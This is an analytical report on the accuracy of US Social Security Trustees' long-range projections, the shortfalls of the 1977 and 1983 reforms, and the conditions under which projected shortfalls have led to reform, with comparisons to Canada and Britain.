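An accurate overall projection can also hide errors in its parts. In an earlier exchange, in January 2013, actuaries at the Social Security Administration defended their record with a 1983 projection that life expectancy at 65 in 2010 would be 18.8 years for men and women combined. The later estimate was 18.7. But reports of that period overestimated how long women would live and underestimated how long men would, and the two errors largely canceled out in the average.

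The three outside panels that met in the period recommended assuming faster gains in life expectancy, which would have worsened the projected balance, and faster wage growth, which would have improved it. Wages would have mattered more in the near term, so Blahous concluded that adopting all the advice would not have made the projections more accurate. Under the 2011 panel's full set of assumptions, depletion came one year later than the Trustees projected.

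According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, the next panel, in 2015, called the Trustees' methods basically sound but estimated a larger 75-year deficit, 3.42 percent of payroll compared with the Trustees' 2.68 percent. By 2023 the Trustees' figure had risen to 3.61 percent. Part of that increase would have happened anyway, because the valuation period moves forward each year.

### Slow revisions

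A forecaster who uses all the available news should not be able to predict the next revision. If last year's revision to a projection helps to predict this year's, the forecaster took in only part of the news the first time. Lahiri, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Inefficiency in Social Security Trust Funds Forecasts*, tested the reports of 1980 to 2020 in this way. For each future year they estimated:

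this report's revision = constant + b × the previous report's revision

This test doesn't require actual outcomes, so it works even for projections of 2095. A value of b near zero means that revisions are unpredictable, as they should be. For cost rates up to ten years ahead, b was 0.03 in the reports of the 1980s, 0.68 in the 1990s, 0.81 in the 2000s and 0.30 in the 2010s. In the 2000s, if the Trustees raised the projected cost rate for 2012 by one point in one report, they would on average have raised it by another 0.8 points in the next.

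Lahiri and colleagues also found that the growth in errors that Kashin and colleagues reported had largely reversed in reports since about 2005, but their evidence for a lasting improvement is mixed. The value for the 2010s is still well above zero for near-term projections. The errors also seem to move in cycles of about ten years, with swings that grow over time, so the improvement may be the favorable half of a cycle.

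Lahiri and colleagues are harshest about forecasts more than about 40 years ahead, which they write "do not seem to have any redeeming value". They found that revisions to these forecasts in the 2010s were small and random, which suggests that the forecasters mostly kept to their earlier beliefs. The criticism is fair if the forecasts are read as predictions, but a 75-year projection can still show that the taxes and benefits now in law do not match under stated assumptions.

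The critics disagree about why the revisions came slowly. Drawing on confidential interviews with people throughout the forecasting process, Kashin, King and Soneji argue in *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* that the method left too much to informal judgment. For mortality alone, the actuaries had to choose 210 long-run rates of decline, one for each combination of age group, sex, cause of death and cost scenario, and still had to choose 150 after 2012. In their account, as Social Security became more contentious, the actuaries tried to shield their forecasts from political pressure but also resisted changes that the data justified.

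Warshawsky saw no evidence in this work that anyone had pressed the actuary to alter assumptions. He also thought it neglected the working group of officials and public trustees, which had sometimes pushed through changes over the actuary's resistance. He suggested instead that the chief actuary played down the program's problems to delay benefit cuts. His main example was the disability program, whose costs the projections had underestimated since 2000. But a pattern of underestimates cannot show what anyone intended.

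The actuaries' usual practice would produce the same pattern without any such motive. In their 2013 note they wrote that they generally change their methods in small steps because large changes from one report to the next could affect national policy. Adjusting to new information gradually leads to successive revisions in the same direction. The actuaries also cited the two public trustees, then from different parties, as a safeguard against political bias, but those seats are now vacant.

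### What the errors mean for reform estimates

The actuaries also estimate how proposed laws would change the program's finances. Kashin and colleagues examined 110 such estimates, covering 93 proposals since 2000. The estimated effect was smaller than the average forecasting error since 2000 in 42 percent of cases, and smaller than the largest error in 95 percent.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to this comparison. *Scoring Social Security Proposals* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2016) describes his example of a policy that pays out $1 million today. The projected balance 75 years from now is very uncertain with or without the payment, but most of that uncertainty is common to both projections, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

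Their reply puts the argument into a formula. Let B be the projection under current law and C the projection under the proposal. The uncertainty of the estimated effect is then:

variance of (C − B) = [1 + a(a − 2r)] × variance of B

Here a is the standard deviation of C divided by that of B, and r is the correlation between their errors. If a and r are both close to 1, as in Diamond's example, the result is close to zero. The effect is at least as uncertain as the baseline only when a is at least twice r. Kashin and colleagues say this condition holds, because real proposals are large and complicated. Using all proposals scored since 2000, they estimate a at 3.5 and r at 0.51.

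Those two estimates probably do not settle the matter. They come from comparing projections for different proposals, which vary widely because their sponsors wanted different things, so they do not measure how far any estimate was from the truth. A one-point increase in the payroll tax would raise income by close to 1 percent of payroll whether births rise or fall, so its effect can still be estimated despite the forecasting errors since 2000.

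The 42 percent figure is more relevant to whether a reform will be enough. A tax increase sized to exactly close the projected gap will raise a fairly predictable amount, but the actual gap may turn out to be larger.

### Fewer births, more deaths

Kashin and colleagues found that the fertility projections also made the program's finances look better than they were. The 2010 report overestimated that year's fertility rate by 0.15 children per woman, which amounted to about 315,000 extra births, or 8 percent of the actual number. The recession accounted for a fall of about 5 percent, and the Trustees had final birth data only up to 2006. Legal immigration was much easier to project because Congress sets its level, and the error for 2010 was below 1 percent.

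The Trustees kept expecting births to recover. In the Social Security Administration's *2024 OASDI Trustees Report* (2024), they still attributed part of the low birth rate to women having children later in life, although they lowered the rate they expected it to return to. They had some historical reason to expect a recovery. By their figures, the rate fell from 3.31 children per woman in 1918 to 2.15 in 1936 and then rose to 3.68 in 1957.

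Fertility updates worsened the 75-year balance by 0.35 percent of payroll in 2026, mostly because of a further cut to the assumed fertility rate. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College said the recognition that births would not rebound was long overdue.

Death rates were higher than expected. Goss and his colleagues had warned in 2015 that another turning point might be near. The 2020 report, published that April, left out the pandemic, which raised death rates sharply until 2023. According to a June 2026 presentation by the Social Security Administration, adding data for 2024 led the actuaries to project higher death rates than they had a year earlier. The new mortality data improved the balance by 0.09 percent of payroll.

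Higher death rates among pensioners reduce costs immediately, long before fewer births reduce revenue. The Center for Retirement Research finds the 2026 assumptions on mortality and productivity unpersuasive and says they hide the full effect of lower births and immigration.

### A depletion date that barely moves

The year in which the Trustees expect the combined reserves to run out has been stable. It has ranged from 2029 to 2042 in the reports since 1991, and since 2012 it has always been 2033, 2034 or 2035, despite a pandemic and a burst of inflation.

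The Trustees' past errors suggest that the projected depletion date should have moved more than it did. In 2034 they expect cost to exceed tax income by 2.60 percent of payroll, about a sixth of a year's cost, so an error of 17 points in the trust fund ratio moves the depletion date by roughly a year. The Congressional Research Service found average errors of 64 points at ten years and 106 points at 15, which would move the date by about four years and six years. In 2012 the projected depletion date was 21 years away, further ahead than either of those periods.

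Some of this stability is expected, because depletion is now only eight years away and projection errors shrink as the date gets closer. Lowering the fertility assumption also barely changes the depletion date.

Offsetting changes explain some of the rest. In 2026 a better near-term outlook for productivity and earnings largely canceled the effects of lower immigration and the 2025 tax law. These changes had separate causes, so future changes may not cancel out. The actuaries' habit of revising in small steps may also have kept the date stable, though nobody has measured by how much.

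The projected long-range balance was far less stable than the depletion date. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, the long-range deficit projected in 2026, 4.42 percent of payroll, is 2.3 times the one projected in 2010 and the largest in nearly half a century. The steady depletion date is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, and it can't be checked against an outcome until the reserves run out.

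## Why the reforms of 1977 and 1983 fell short

Congress passed two large reforms of Social Security within six years, and official projections showed that each would be enough for decades. The 1977 amendments failed in the short run. By 1980 the Trustees expected the retirement fund to run out of money within about two years, although their estimate of the 75-year deficit had hardly changed. The 1983 amendments have kept Social Security paying full benefits for more than 40 years, but the 75-year balance they achieved had disappeared by the next report. By 1994 the projected long-range deficit was as large as the one Congress had closed in 1983.

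### The indexing formula of 1972

Before 1972, pensions rose only when Congress voted to raise them. That year Congress tied future increases to consumer prices and the cap on taxable earnings to average wages. This protected retired people from inflation, but it also compensated new retirees for inflation twice.

At the time, a new pension was a set of percentages applied to the worker's average past earnings, which were not adjusted for inflation. The 1972 law raised the percentages each year in line with prices. But wages also tend to rise with prices, so inflation raised the earnings too. Suppose prices and wages both doubled, so that pay bought no more than before. The percentages would double, and so, eventually, would the average earnings of new retirees. A new pension would then be somewhat less than four times as large, because the formula applied lower percentages to higher earnings.

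The replacement rate, a new pension as a percentage of pay just before retirement, therefore depended on how fast prices and wages grew. According to *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund Part II* (2023), published by the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns for balanced budgets, the rate for an average earner retiring at 65 was 42 percent in 1972 and could have been anywhere from 37 to 79 percent in 2052. For someone earning half the average wage, it could have reached 130 percent.

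In 1972 the actuaries assumed that prices would rise by about 2.75 percent a year in the long run and wages by 5 percent. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials Related to Social Security Financing* (1981), prices rose by 6.2 percent in 1973, 11.0 percent in 1974 and 9.1 percent in 1975. Wages rose more slowly than prices in 1974 and 1975, and unemployment reached 8.5 percent in 1975, compared with the 4.2 percent assumed in 1972.

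The projected 75-year deficit grew from 0.32 percent of payroll in the 1973 report to 8.20 percent in the 1977 report. The Trustees expected the disability fund to be empty by 1979 and the retirement fund by the mid-1980s.

### The 1977 amendments

The 1977 law replaced the faulty formula with the one still in use, which adjusts past earnings to the wage level near retirement and applies fixed percentages to them. Inflation now enters the calculation only once. The law also scheduled payroll tax increases that reached the present 12.4 percent in 1990, and raised the cap on taxable earnings from $17,700 in 1978 to $29,700 in 1981.

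According to the Senate Finance Committee, the average cost rate over 75 years fell from 19.19 to 13.58 percent of payroll, while the average tax rate rose from 10.99 to 12.12 percent. Lower benefits from the formula change therefore provided about five-sixths of the improvement. Congress passed the law knowing that a deficit of 1.46 percent of payroll remained.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1977 amendments were expected to correct the program's finances for about 50 years. Snee and Ross of the Social Security Administration wrote that the amendments made future benefits and costs "much more predictable". The formula change did make new pensions more predictable, but pensions already being paid still rose with prices, while revenue depended on wages and employment.

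| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, assumed | 5.4% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Inflation, actual | 7.7% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Real wage growth, assumed | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Real wage growth, actual | 0.5% | −3.1% | −5.0% | −0.9% |
| Unemployment, assumed | 6.3% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Unemployment, actual | 6.0% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 7.8% |

This table draws on the Senate Finance Committee's figures. The assumptions are those the actuaries used in 1977, and the "actual" figures for 1981 are estimates made that year. By these figures, prices rose by 51 percent over the four years instead of 21 percent, and average pay after inflation fell by about 7 percent instead of rising by 10 percent, ending about 16 percent below the forecast. Because pensions kept up with prices while pay did not, they took a larger share of payroll. Higher unemployment in 1980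 and 1981 then reduced the number of people paying the tax.

Almost all of the forecast error in dollars was in spending. From 1978 to 1981 the program took in $458 billion against a forecast of $455 billion, but it spent $472 billion against a forecast of $449 billion. Income was close to the forecast probably because inflation raised wages in dollars, which made up for the lost jobs. A pension program can therefore run into trouble when prices outrun wages, even if its revenue in dollars is on target. After the recession began in 2007, by contrast, spending was close to projection but revenue fell well short.

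### Why the 1977 plan had so little margin

A larger reserve would have given Congress more time to act. Reserves fell from slightly more than a year's cost in 1970 to 37 percent of a year's cost at the start of 1978. Congress phased in the tax increases, with the first large one in 1981, so reserves would keep shrinking until then even if the forecast was right.

In September 1980 the agency's chief actuary, Bartlett, reported in *Current Developments in Social Security Financing* that the retirement fund would be unable to pay benefits by late 1981 or early 1982, even under the most optimistic assumptions. Two years earlier, the Trustees had expected combined reserves at the start of 1983 to be 30 percent of a year's cost, or 15 percent under their pessimistic assumptions. By 1980 their intermediate projection was 8 percent. New economic assumptions alone had lowered the projection by 35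 points, but fewer disability claims than expected had offset part of the drop.

The fund ran short somewhat later than Bartlett expected, partly because Congress moved tax revenue to it from the disability fund. Myers, a former chief actuary, reports in *Financial Status of the Social Security Program* that it held $10.0 billion at the end of October 1982, about $1 billion less than it needed for the November payments. The fund borrowed from the disability fund and from Medicare's hospital insurance fund to pay benefits on time. Myers also found that results in 1981 were worse than the pessimistic estimate made in 1977.

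Bartlett compared the Trustees' forecast with those of two commercial firms, which also underestimated inflation. In December 1977 Data Resources expected prices to rise by 5.6 percent in 1979 and 5.4 percent in 1980, and Chase Econometrics expected 6.0 and 6.3 percent. Prices actually rose by 11.5 and 13.5 percent. Bartlett concluded that the intermediate assumptions had been reasonable when the Trustees chose them, but that the pessimistic set had not given policymakers enough warning.

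The method also contributed to the problem, because the actuaries assumed that the economy would move smoothly to its long-run path and stay there, with no further recessions. In 1980 the Congressional Research Service and the actuaries tested the effect of normal ups and downs around the same average growth. They projected that the combined reserves of Social Security and Medicare's hospital fund would be 19 percent of a year's cost in 1990 on the smooth path, but 2 percent with a slow recovery and continued cycles. Recoveries can make up for recessions over time, but only if the fund has enough money to last until the recovery.

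The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, then reviewed the projections. Most of the experts interviewed for its *Social Security Actuarial Projections* (1983) thought the assumptions had been generally too optimistic from 1973 through 1982, though they were judging with hindsight, after a decade in which nearly every surprise had been bad for the program. Most also wanted the actuaries to have more independence, though they considered the actuarial methods appropriate. GAO concluded that the evidence neither proved nor disproved that the assumptions were always reasonable. It also found no agreed standard for how large an error in a 75-year projection was acceptable.

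### How the 1983 amendments reached balance

Between the 1982 and 1983 reports, the long-range balance moved from −1.82 to +0.02 percent of payroll. The law had to improve the balance by slightly more than that, because the outlook worsened while Congress was at work. Koitz (1997) reports in *Social Security Financing Reform*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, that the deficit under the newer assumptions was 2.09 percent of payroll before the law passed. The average cost rate was 14.38 percent and the average income rate 12.29 percent. After the reform, they were 12.84 and 12.87 percent, so lower cost provided almost three-quarters of the improvement.

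Two measures in the 1983 law worked quickly, according to GAO's *Social Security Financing* (1983). One delayed the yearly cost-of-living increase by six months, lowering what pensioners receive over their lifetimes, and the other made part of better-off pensioners' benefits subject to income tax. The law also brought newly hired federal employees into the program. It kept the 12.4 percent payroll tax rate that the 1977 law had scheduled for 1990, but moved up some of the increases leading to it. The slowest measure gradually raised the normal retirement age from 65 to 67 between 2000 and 2022.

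In 1983, Congress planned more cautiously for the near term than for the long term, a difference the Congressional Research Service attributes to the failure of the 1977 plan. The committees checked whether the program would survive the 1980s under pessimistic assumptions, but used only the intermediate assumptions for the 75-year projection. Koitz explains that after 18 months of argument about the size of the problem, using pessimistic assumptions for the long run would have looked like exaggeration.

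The near-term plan had room for error, and the economy then did better than expected. Reserves reached $331 billion at the end of 1992, compared with the projected $245 billion. The long-range plan had almost no room for error. Under the pessimistic assumptions, the reformed program would have a 75-year deficit of 3.51 percent of payroll and run out of reserves in 2027.

### The 75-year window

Even when the 75-year balance is zero, income can differ from cost in individual years. The Trustees' intermediate projection of June 1983, as reproduced by Koitz, shows the yearly differences within the 75-year average.

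| | 1983 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rate | 11.24 | 12.71 | 12.78 | 12.82 | 12.95 | 13.08 | 13.16 | 13.17 |
| Cost rate | 11.49 | 11.27 | 10.08 | 10.31 | 12.76 | 14.73 | 15.27 | 15.44 |
| Annual balance | −0.24 | +1.44 | +2.71 | +2.51 | +0.19 | −1.65 | −2.11 | −2.27 |
| Reserves, % of a year's cost | 15 | 38 | 234 | 491 | 538 | 437 | 192 | 54 |

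The large postwar generation would be working until about 2010, and its taxes would produce large surpluses. After 2020 that generation would be retired, and the program would run deficits every year. The surpluses and deficits canceled out over the 75 years, but the deficits were still growing slowly at the end. Myers pointed out that the reserves would have run out a few years after 2060.

Each new report moves the 75-year window forward by one year, which adds another deficit year at the end. As a simplified example, suppose the window is four years and a program starts with no reserves, earns no interest and has the same payroll every year. Its annual balances are +2, +1, −1 and −2 percent of payroll, and they stay at −2 percent after that. Everything happens as projected.

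| Years covered | Annual balances | Reserves at start | Average balance | Average counting reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +2, +1, −1, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–5 | +1, −1, −2, −2 | 2 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3–6 | −1, −2, −2, −2 | 3 | −1.75 | −1.00 |
| 4–7 | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

The plan is balanced in its first year and in deficit in its second, even though no forecast was wrong. If the average includes reserves, as today's official measure does, it falls by 0.50 each year, because the new deficit of 2 is spread over four years. An average that excludes reserves falls faster at first, because a past surplus drops out of the calculation.

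According to the Social Security Trustees, the actuaries used a simple average of yearly rates until 1988, when they switched to present values. The 1984 report's 75-year projection dropped 1983, which had a deficit of 0.24 percent of payroll, and added 2058, which had a deficit of about 2.3 percent. Under the simple average, that difference of about 2.1 points, spread over 75 years, lowers the balance by 0.03 percent of payroll, which matches the official figure for that year's effect.

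In October 1983 the chief actuary, Ballantyne, wrote in *Actuarial Status of the Old-Age and Survivors Insurance and Disability Insurance* that the 75-year balance was a moving average, recomputed each year, and that substantial deficits would follow the surpluses. Congress did not have this information in a usable form when it voted. The committee reports gave yearly figures only to 1992, and beyond that they gave only each provision's effect on the 75-year average. The table of surpluses and deficits appeared three months after the vote. Some of the program's supporters had proposed shortening the 75-year period to 50 years or less, which would have removed most of the deficit from the calculation without changing the program.

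### The 4.44 points lost since 1983

Social Security's long-range actuarial balance was −4.42 percent of payroll in the 2026 report, 4.44 points worse than in 1983. *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter 2026), by two Social Security Administration actuaries, adds up the official explanations of each year's change.

| Cause | Change in balance, % of payroll | Share of total |
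|---|---|---|
| Valuation period | −2.51 | 56% |
| Economic data and assumptions | −0.90 | 20% |
| Demographic data and assumptions | −0.51 | 12% |
| Disability data and assumptions | −0.31 | 7% |
| Legislation and regulation | −0.26 | 6% |
| Methods and program data | +0.05 | −1% |
| Total | −4.44 | 100% |

The moving projection window is the largest cause of the shortfall. New laws contributed little, and almost all of their effect is recent. The laws newly included in the 2025 and 2026 reports lowered the balance by 0.16 points in each report, while those passed between 1983 and 2024 raised it slightly overall.

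Most of the economic loss came early. By the 1994 report, economic changes had lowered the balance by 0.81 points. They then raised it by 0.63 points between 1995 and 2002, partly because the government changed how it measures consumer prices, and lowered it by 0.71 points after that. The total of −0.90 is the net result of these changes.

Demographic changes lowered the balance by a net 0.07 points over the four decades to the 2025 report, then by another 0.44 points in the 2026 report alone. The earlier effect was small because several errors in the 1983 plan had offset one another, not because the plan had forecast births, deaths and immigration accurately. The plan assumed 2.0 children per woman, but the rate in 2025 was about 1.59. It also assumed net immigration of 400,000 a year, while the Trustees now expect an average of about 1.14 million over the next 75 years. Much of the loss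 from fewer births reached the balance only when the Trustees cut their fertility assumption.

Changes in method also nearly cancel out in total, but some individual revisions were large. Method changes lowered the balance by 0.33 points in 1985, when the actuaries corrected the ages they assumed for immigrants, and raised it by 0.35 points in 2013. The balance fell most in 1994, by 0.66 points. In that year's report, the Trustees lowered their wage assumptions, raised their disability assumptions, and projected higher average benefits because of new earnings data.

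### Slower wages and a shrinking taxed share

The 1983 plan assumed that real wages would grow by 1.5 percent a year in the long run, with wages rising 5.5 percent and prices 4.0 percent. Real wage growth has averaged about 0.9 percent over the past 20 years, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026). Over 20 years, this difference leaves average pay about 11 percent lower than it would have been at the assumed rate.

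Actual growth was slightly below even the pessimistic assumption of 1983, 1.0 percent. The error was smaller than those of the 1970s but lasted much longer, so no single year looked like a crisis. The Trustees lowered their long-run assumption in stages to 0.9 percent by 1997, which turned out to be close to the actual rate. They have since raised it to 1.14 percent.

According to the 2026 sensitivity tests, lowering assumed growth from 1.5 to 1.14 percent would worsen the balance by about 0.7 points. That is most of the official economic loss of 0.90 points, which also includes changes in unemployment, interest rates and other factors.

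The program also taxed a smaller share of wages than Congress had planned. In 1977 Congress raised the cap on taxable wages so that the payroll tax would eventually apply to about 91 percent of all wages. According to the Trustees, the share has been near 83 percent since 2000, because pay at the top rose much faster than the average wage that sets the cap.

If 95 workers earn $50,000, five earn $200,000, and taxable pay is capped at $120,000, the tax covers 93 percent of their pay. If the top five salaries then double and the others do not change, total pay and the average wage both rise by 17 percent. The cap, which is indexed to the average wage, rises to about $141,000. But taxable pay rises by only 2 percent, and the taxed share falls to 81 percent. The index was meant to protect the tax base, but it works only if pay grows at about the same rate throughout the workforce.

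The program's net loss is smaller than its loss of revenue because people earn pensions only on taxed pay. The Senate Finance Committee's staff estimated that every $2 gained from a higher cap eventually adds $1 in benefits. When the taxed share falls, every $2 of lost revenue should likewise reduce benefits by $1, but decades later. Based on the 2026 sensitivity test, a six-percentage-point fall in the taxed share would worsen the 75-year balance by roughly 0.75 percent of payroll.

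That estimate and the one for wages together exceed the entire official economic loss. Both apply present-day rules of thumb to past changes, so neither is exact. Some of the loss may also be counted under methods and program data, a category that includes updates to the earnings records used to project benefits. Improvements in other economic assumptions probably offset part of the loss too. For example, the 1983 plan assumed long-run unemployment of 5.5 percent, and the Trustees now assume 4.5 percent.

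### Visible shortfalls and surprises

The deficit of 1.46 percent of payroll that Congress left in 1977 was visible at enactment because it followed from the plan's own assumptions. A further shortfall came as a surprise, because the inflation and falling real wages of the next four years differed from those assumptions.

Separating the visible shortfall from later bad news is harder for the 1983 law because the valuation-period loss of 2.51 points includes both. About half of that loss was visible in the 1983 projections, and the rest depended on later surprises. If the annual deficit had leveled off at 2.3 percent of payroll after 2058, close to the 1983 projection, each new report would have lowered the balance by 2.3 ÷ 75, or 0.03 points, for a total of about 1.3 points over 43 reports. In the official figures, the yearly effect starts at 0.03 points but reaches 0.08 by the late 1990s,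 because worse assumptions had made the distant deficits larger. The projected deficit for 2100, the latest year added, is 6.57 percent of payroll.

Congress could have found the visible part of the shortfall by looking at the last years of the projection as well as the average. Closing it would have taken lower benefits or higher taxes worth about 2.3 percent of payroll by the 2050s, on top of what the law already did, which was a large change but one whose size was known.

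The cost of protecting the program against surprises is less definite. To stay solvent for 75 years under the pessimistic assumptions, the program would have needed 3.51 percent of payroll beyond the 2.07 percent the law provided, making the reform nearly three times as large. So far, that would have been more than the program needed. The cost rate in 2025 was 15.24 percent of payroll, between the 1983 projections of about 13.7 percent (intermediate) and about 17.3 percent (pessimistic).

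## When a projected shortfall leads to reform

Social Security's trustees have projected a long-range shortfall in every annual report since 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress has passed no major reform of the program in that time. It passed the 1983 amendments a few months before the program would have missed payments. This suggests that Congress passes major reform only in an emergency.

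Separating warnings from deadlines helps test that claim. A warning is a deficit projected over 75 years, such as the current 4.42 percent of payroll, with no set date on which anyone loses money. A deadline is a near date on which payments shrink unless legislators act. The depletion date of the US retirement fund becomes a deadline as it approaches.

### The deadline of 1983

In 1981 the Trustees expected that the retirement fund would be unable to pay benefits on time from the second half of 1982, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Social Security Reform Lessons from the Greenspan Commission*. That May, the Reagan administration proposed deep benefit cuts, especially for people who retired early. *We Worked on the Greenspan Commission* (Altman, Blouin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Senate voted 96 to 0 against any change that would "precipitously and unfairly penalize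 early retirees". Reagan then set up a bipartisan commission under the economist Alan Greenspan. Its report was due at the end of 1982, two months after the midterm elections.

Congress also moved the deadline. A 1981 law let the retirement fund borrow from other trust funds, but only enough to pay benefits through June 1983, a limit that Koitz reports lawmakers set deliberately. In April 1982 the Trustees projected that payments would fall short by July 1983 at the latest. The date was therefore partly a political choice, and it left Congress about six months to act after the commission's report was due.

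Reagan, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each chose five of the 15 commissioners, with no more than three from his own party. The commission met nine times in 1982. By November its members agreed on the size of the problem, but they still had no plan at their last formal meeting, on December 10. According to the Congressional Research Service, one account credits an article by Senator Robert Dole, a Republican, with breaking the deadlock. Dole called for modest steps, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, suggested to him that they try again. Dole, Moynihan, Greenspan and two other members then negotiated with White House officials, largely in secret. Twelve of the 15 commissioners endorsed the result, which closed about two-thirds of the long-range deficit.

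Congress had to close the rest of the gap, and on March 9, 1983, the House voted on two ways to do it. It approved raising the retirement age gradually to 67, by 228 to 202. It then rejected, by 296 to 132, a proposal to instead raise the payroll tax by about half a percentage point each for workers and employers starting in 2010. Both chambers passed the final bill by March 25. Reagan signed it on April 20, about ten weeks before the money for full benefits would have run out.

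Koitz thinks the threat of insolvency may have been the real catalyst. Robert Ball, a member of the commission who had once run Social Security, counted it as one of several causes, along with Greenspan's fair chairmanship and the negotiators' flexibility. Reagan and the Speaker, Tip O'Neill, followed the talks through representatives, and neither committed himself publicly until the last day.

Altman and colleagues argue that Congress did not wait until the last minute, because a House subcommittee was already working on a bill in 1981. That early work did not produce a reform, however. In 1980 and 1981, Congress gave itself more time by letting money move between the funds. It accepted a broad package of tax increases and benefit cuts only after the authority to borrow had expired.

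### Forty years of warnings

The table lists the main US attempts since 1977, with the depletion date that the Trustees were projecting when each one ended.

| Attempt | Projected depletion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 amendments | 1979 (disability fund) | Law |
| 1983 amendments | July 1983 (retirement fund) | Law |
| 1994 shift of payroll tax to the disability fund | 1995 (disability fund) | Law |
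| 1994 entitlement commission | 2029 (combined) | No agreement |
| 1994–96 Advisory Council | 2029 (combined) | Three rival plans |
| 2001 presidential commission | 2038 (combined) | No action |
| 2005 plan for individual accounts | 2041 (combined) | No vote in either chamber |
| 2010 fiscal commission | 2037 (combined) | No action on Social Security |
| 2015 shift of payroll tax to the disability fund | 2016 (disability fund) | Law |

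Every law in the table passed within about two years of a projected depletion, and every attempt without a depletion date that close failed. But no attempt was made between two and 27 years before a projected depletion, so the US record can't show how close the date has to be for reform to pass. The retirement fund is now about six years from projected depletion, which is inside that gap.

The Advisory Council is the clearest case of a warning without a deadline. According to the Social Security Administration's *1994-96 Advisory Council Report*, the council was the first advisory group since 1979 to concentrate on long-term financing. Its 13 members broadly agreed on the size of the problem but split three ways on how to fix it. Six wanted to keep benefits largely as they were and consider investing part of the trust funds in stocks. Five wanted to redirect 5 percentage points of the 12.4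 percent payroll tax into personal accounts, and two wanted smaller accounts paid for by an extra contribution. Koitz wrote in 1997 that there was "no immediate crisis" to help policymakers narrow the options.

The lack of a deadline may not fully explain these failures, because several of the plans were also meant to do more than close the shortfall. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting workers under 55 put up to 4 percentage points of their Social Security payroll tax into individual accounts. He campaigned for this for months and told Congress that by 2042 the system would be "exhausted and bankrupt". His party controlled both chambers, but neither voted on a bill. The accounts would have taken revenue out of the program for decades before reducing its costs, so on their own they would have brought depletion closer. Many opponents objected to the accounts as a change in the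 program's structure, and a nearer deadline might not have won them over.

The 2010 commission's more conventional plan would have raised the cap on taxable earnings, linked the retirement age to life expectancy and reduced cost-of-living increases. Eleven of the 18 commissioners supported it, three short of the number needed to send it to Congress for a vote.

A deadline forces legislators to prevent a missed payment, but when a transfer between funds is enough to do that, they have tended to do nothing more. In 1994 and 2015, the disability fund was about a year from depletion, and Congress responded each time by moving part of the payroll tax to it from the retirement fund. Payments continued in full and nobody's taxes rose, but the transfers did not reduce the combined shortfall, and they left the retirement fund with less money.

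In late 2026 the problem is still unsolved. The Senate Budget Committee held a hearing on it in March, and in October Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen still described it as a funding problem that Congress must confront in *Could your Social Security check shrink?* (2026). The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (2026) projects that the retirement fund will run out in February 2033, a few months after the Trustees' date. The most recent laws with a sizable effect on the long-range deficit increased it. Senators elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, so under the Trustees' projection the fund will run out during their terms.

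### Canada's reform of 1997

Canada reformed its pension plan about 18 years before the plan's fund was projected to run out. The Canada Pension Plan covers workers everywhere except Quebec, which runs a parallel plan. In February 1995 the federal government published a report in which its chief actuary projected that the fund would be empty by 2015. Contributions, shared equally by workers and employers, were then 5.4 percent of covered earnings, and the existing schedule would have raised them to 10.1 percent by 2016. The chief actuary calculated that they would have to reach 14.2 percent by 2030.

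The federal and provincial governments published a consultation paper in February 1996 and held hearings across the country that spring. On February 14, 1997, the federal government and eight of the ten provinces agreed on reforms, which British Columbia and Saskatchewan refused to support. Parliament passed the reforms in December, and they took effect on January 1, 1998. The contribution rate rose from 5.6 percent in 1996 to 9.9 percent in 2003 and was meant to stay there. The law trimmed future benefits but did not change pensions already being paid. It also set up an independent board to invest the larger reserves. Previously, the pension plan had lent most of its reserves to the provinces.

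Several features of the Canadian system made early action easier. The law required finance ministers to review the plan every five years and set contribution rates, so they faced a decision long before any cut would be due. Contributions were also going to rise anyway, so ministers could easily present the actuary's result as a choice between 9.9 percent soon and 14.2 percent later. The long-run rate in the new law was slightly below the 10.1 percent already scheduled for 2016.

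Changing the plan takes the consent of two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population. This requirement meant that governments of different parties shared the blame for a large increase in contributions, though it may also make reform harder. The federal government that made the agreement won an election before the agreement became law.

Canada raised its pension contribution rate by 4.3 percentage points in seven years, almost exactly the increase that the US Trustees calculate Social Security now needs. But Canada's rate started at 5.6 percent, while Americans already pay 12.4 percent. Bills are also easier to block in the US Congress. A Canadian government with a majority can usually pass its own legislation, but changes to Social Security normally need 60 of 100 Senate votes because they cannot use the budget procedure that allows passage by simple majority. Canada's reform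 shows that laws can pass without a deadline, but it doesn't show that the United States could have done the same.

Britain is another counter-example. It had no depletion date, because the Treasury can top up the fund that pays state pensions. The government appointed a three-member Pensions Commission in 2002. Like Greenspan's commission, it settled the size of the problem before it proposed a remedy. In its first report, in 2004, the commission explained that pensioners would become poorer relative to everyone else unless people paid more tax, saved more or worked longer, but it made no recommendations. It published its proposals in 2005. Parliament raised the future state pension age in 2007, and in 2008 it required employers to enroll most workers in a pension automatically, starting in 2012.

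### What waiting costs

The Congressional Research Service has published estimates by the Trustees, drawn from several reports, of the cost of delay. Each estimate is the change that would keep the combined program solvent for 75 years.

| Trustees Report | Payroll tax rise, acting at once | Payroll tax rise, waiting until 2034 | Benefit cut, acting at once | Benefit cut, waiting until 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
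| 2021 | 3.36 points | 4.20 points | 21% | 26% |
| 2025 | 3.65 points | 4.27 points | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| 2026 | 4.25 points | 4.90 points | 25.2% | 28.5% |

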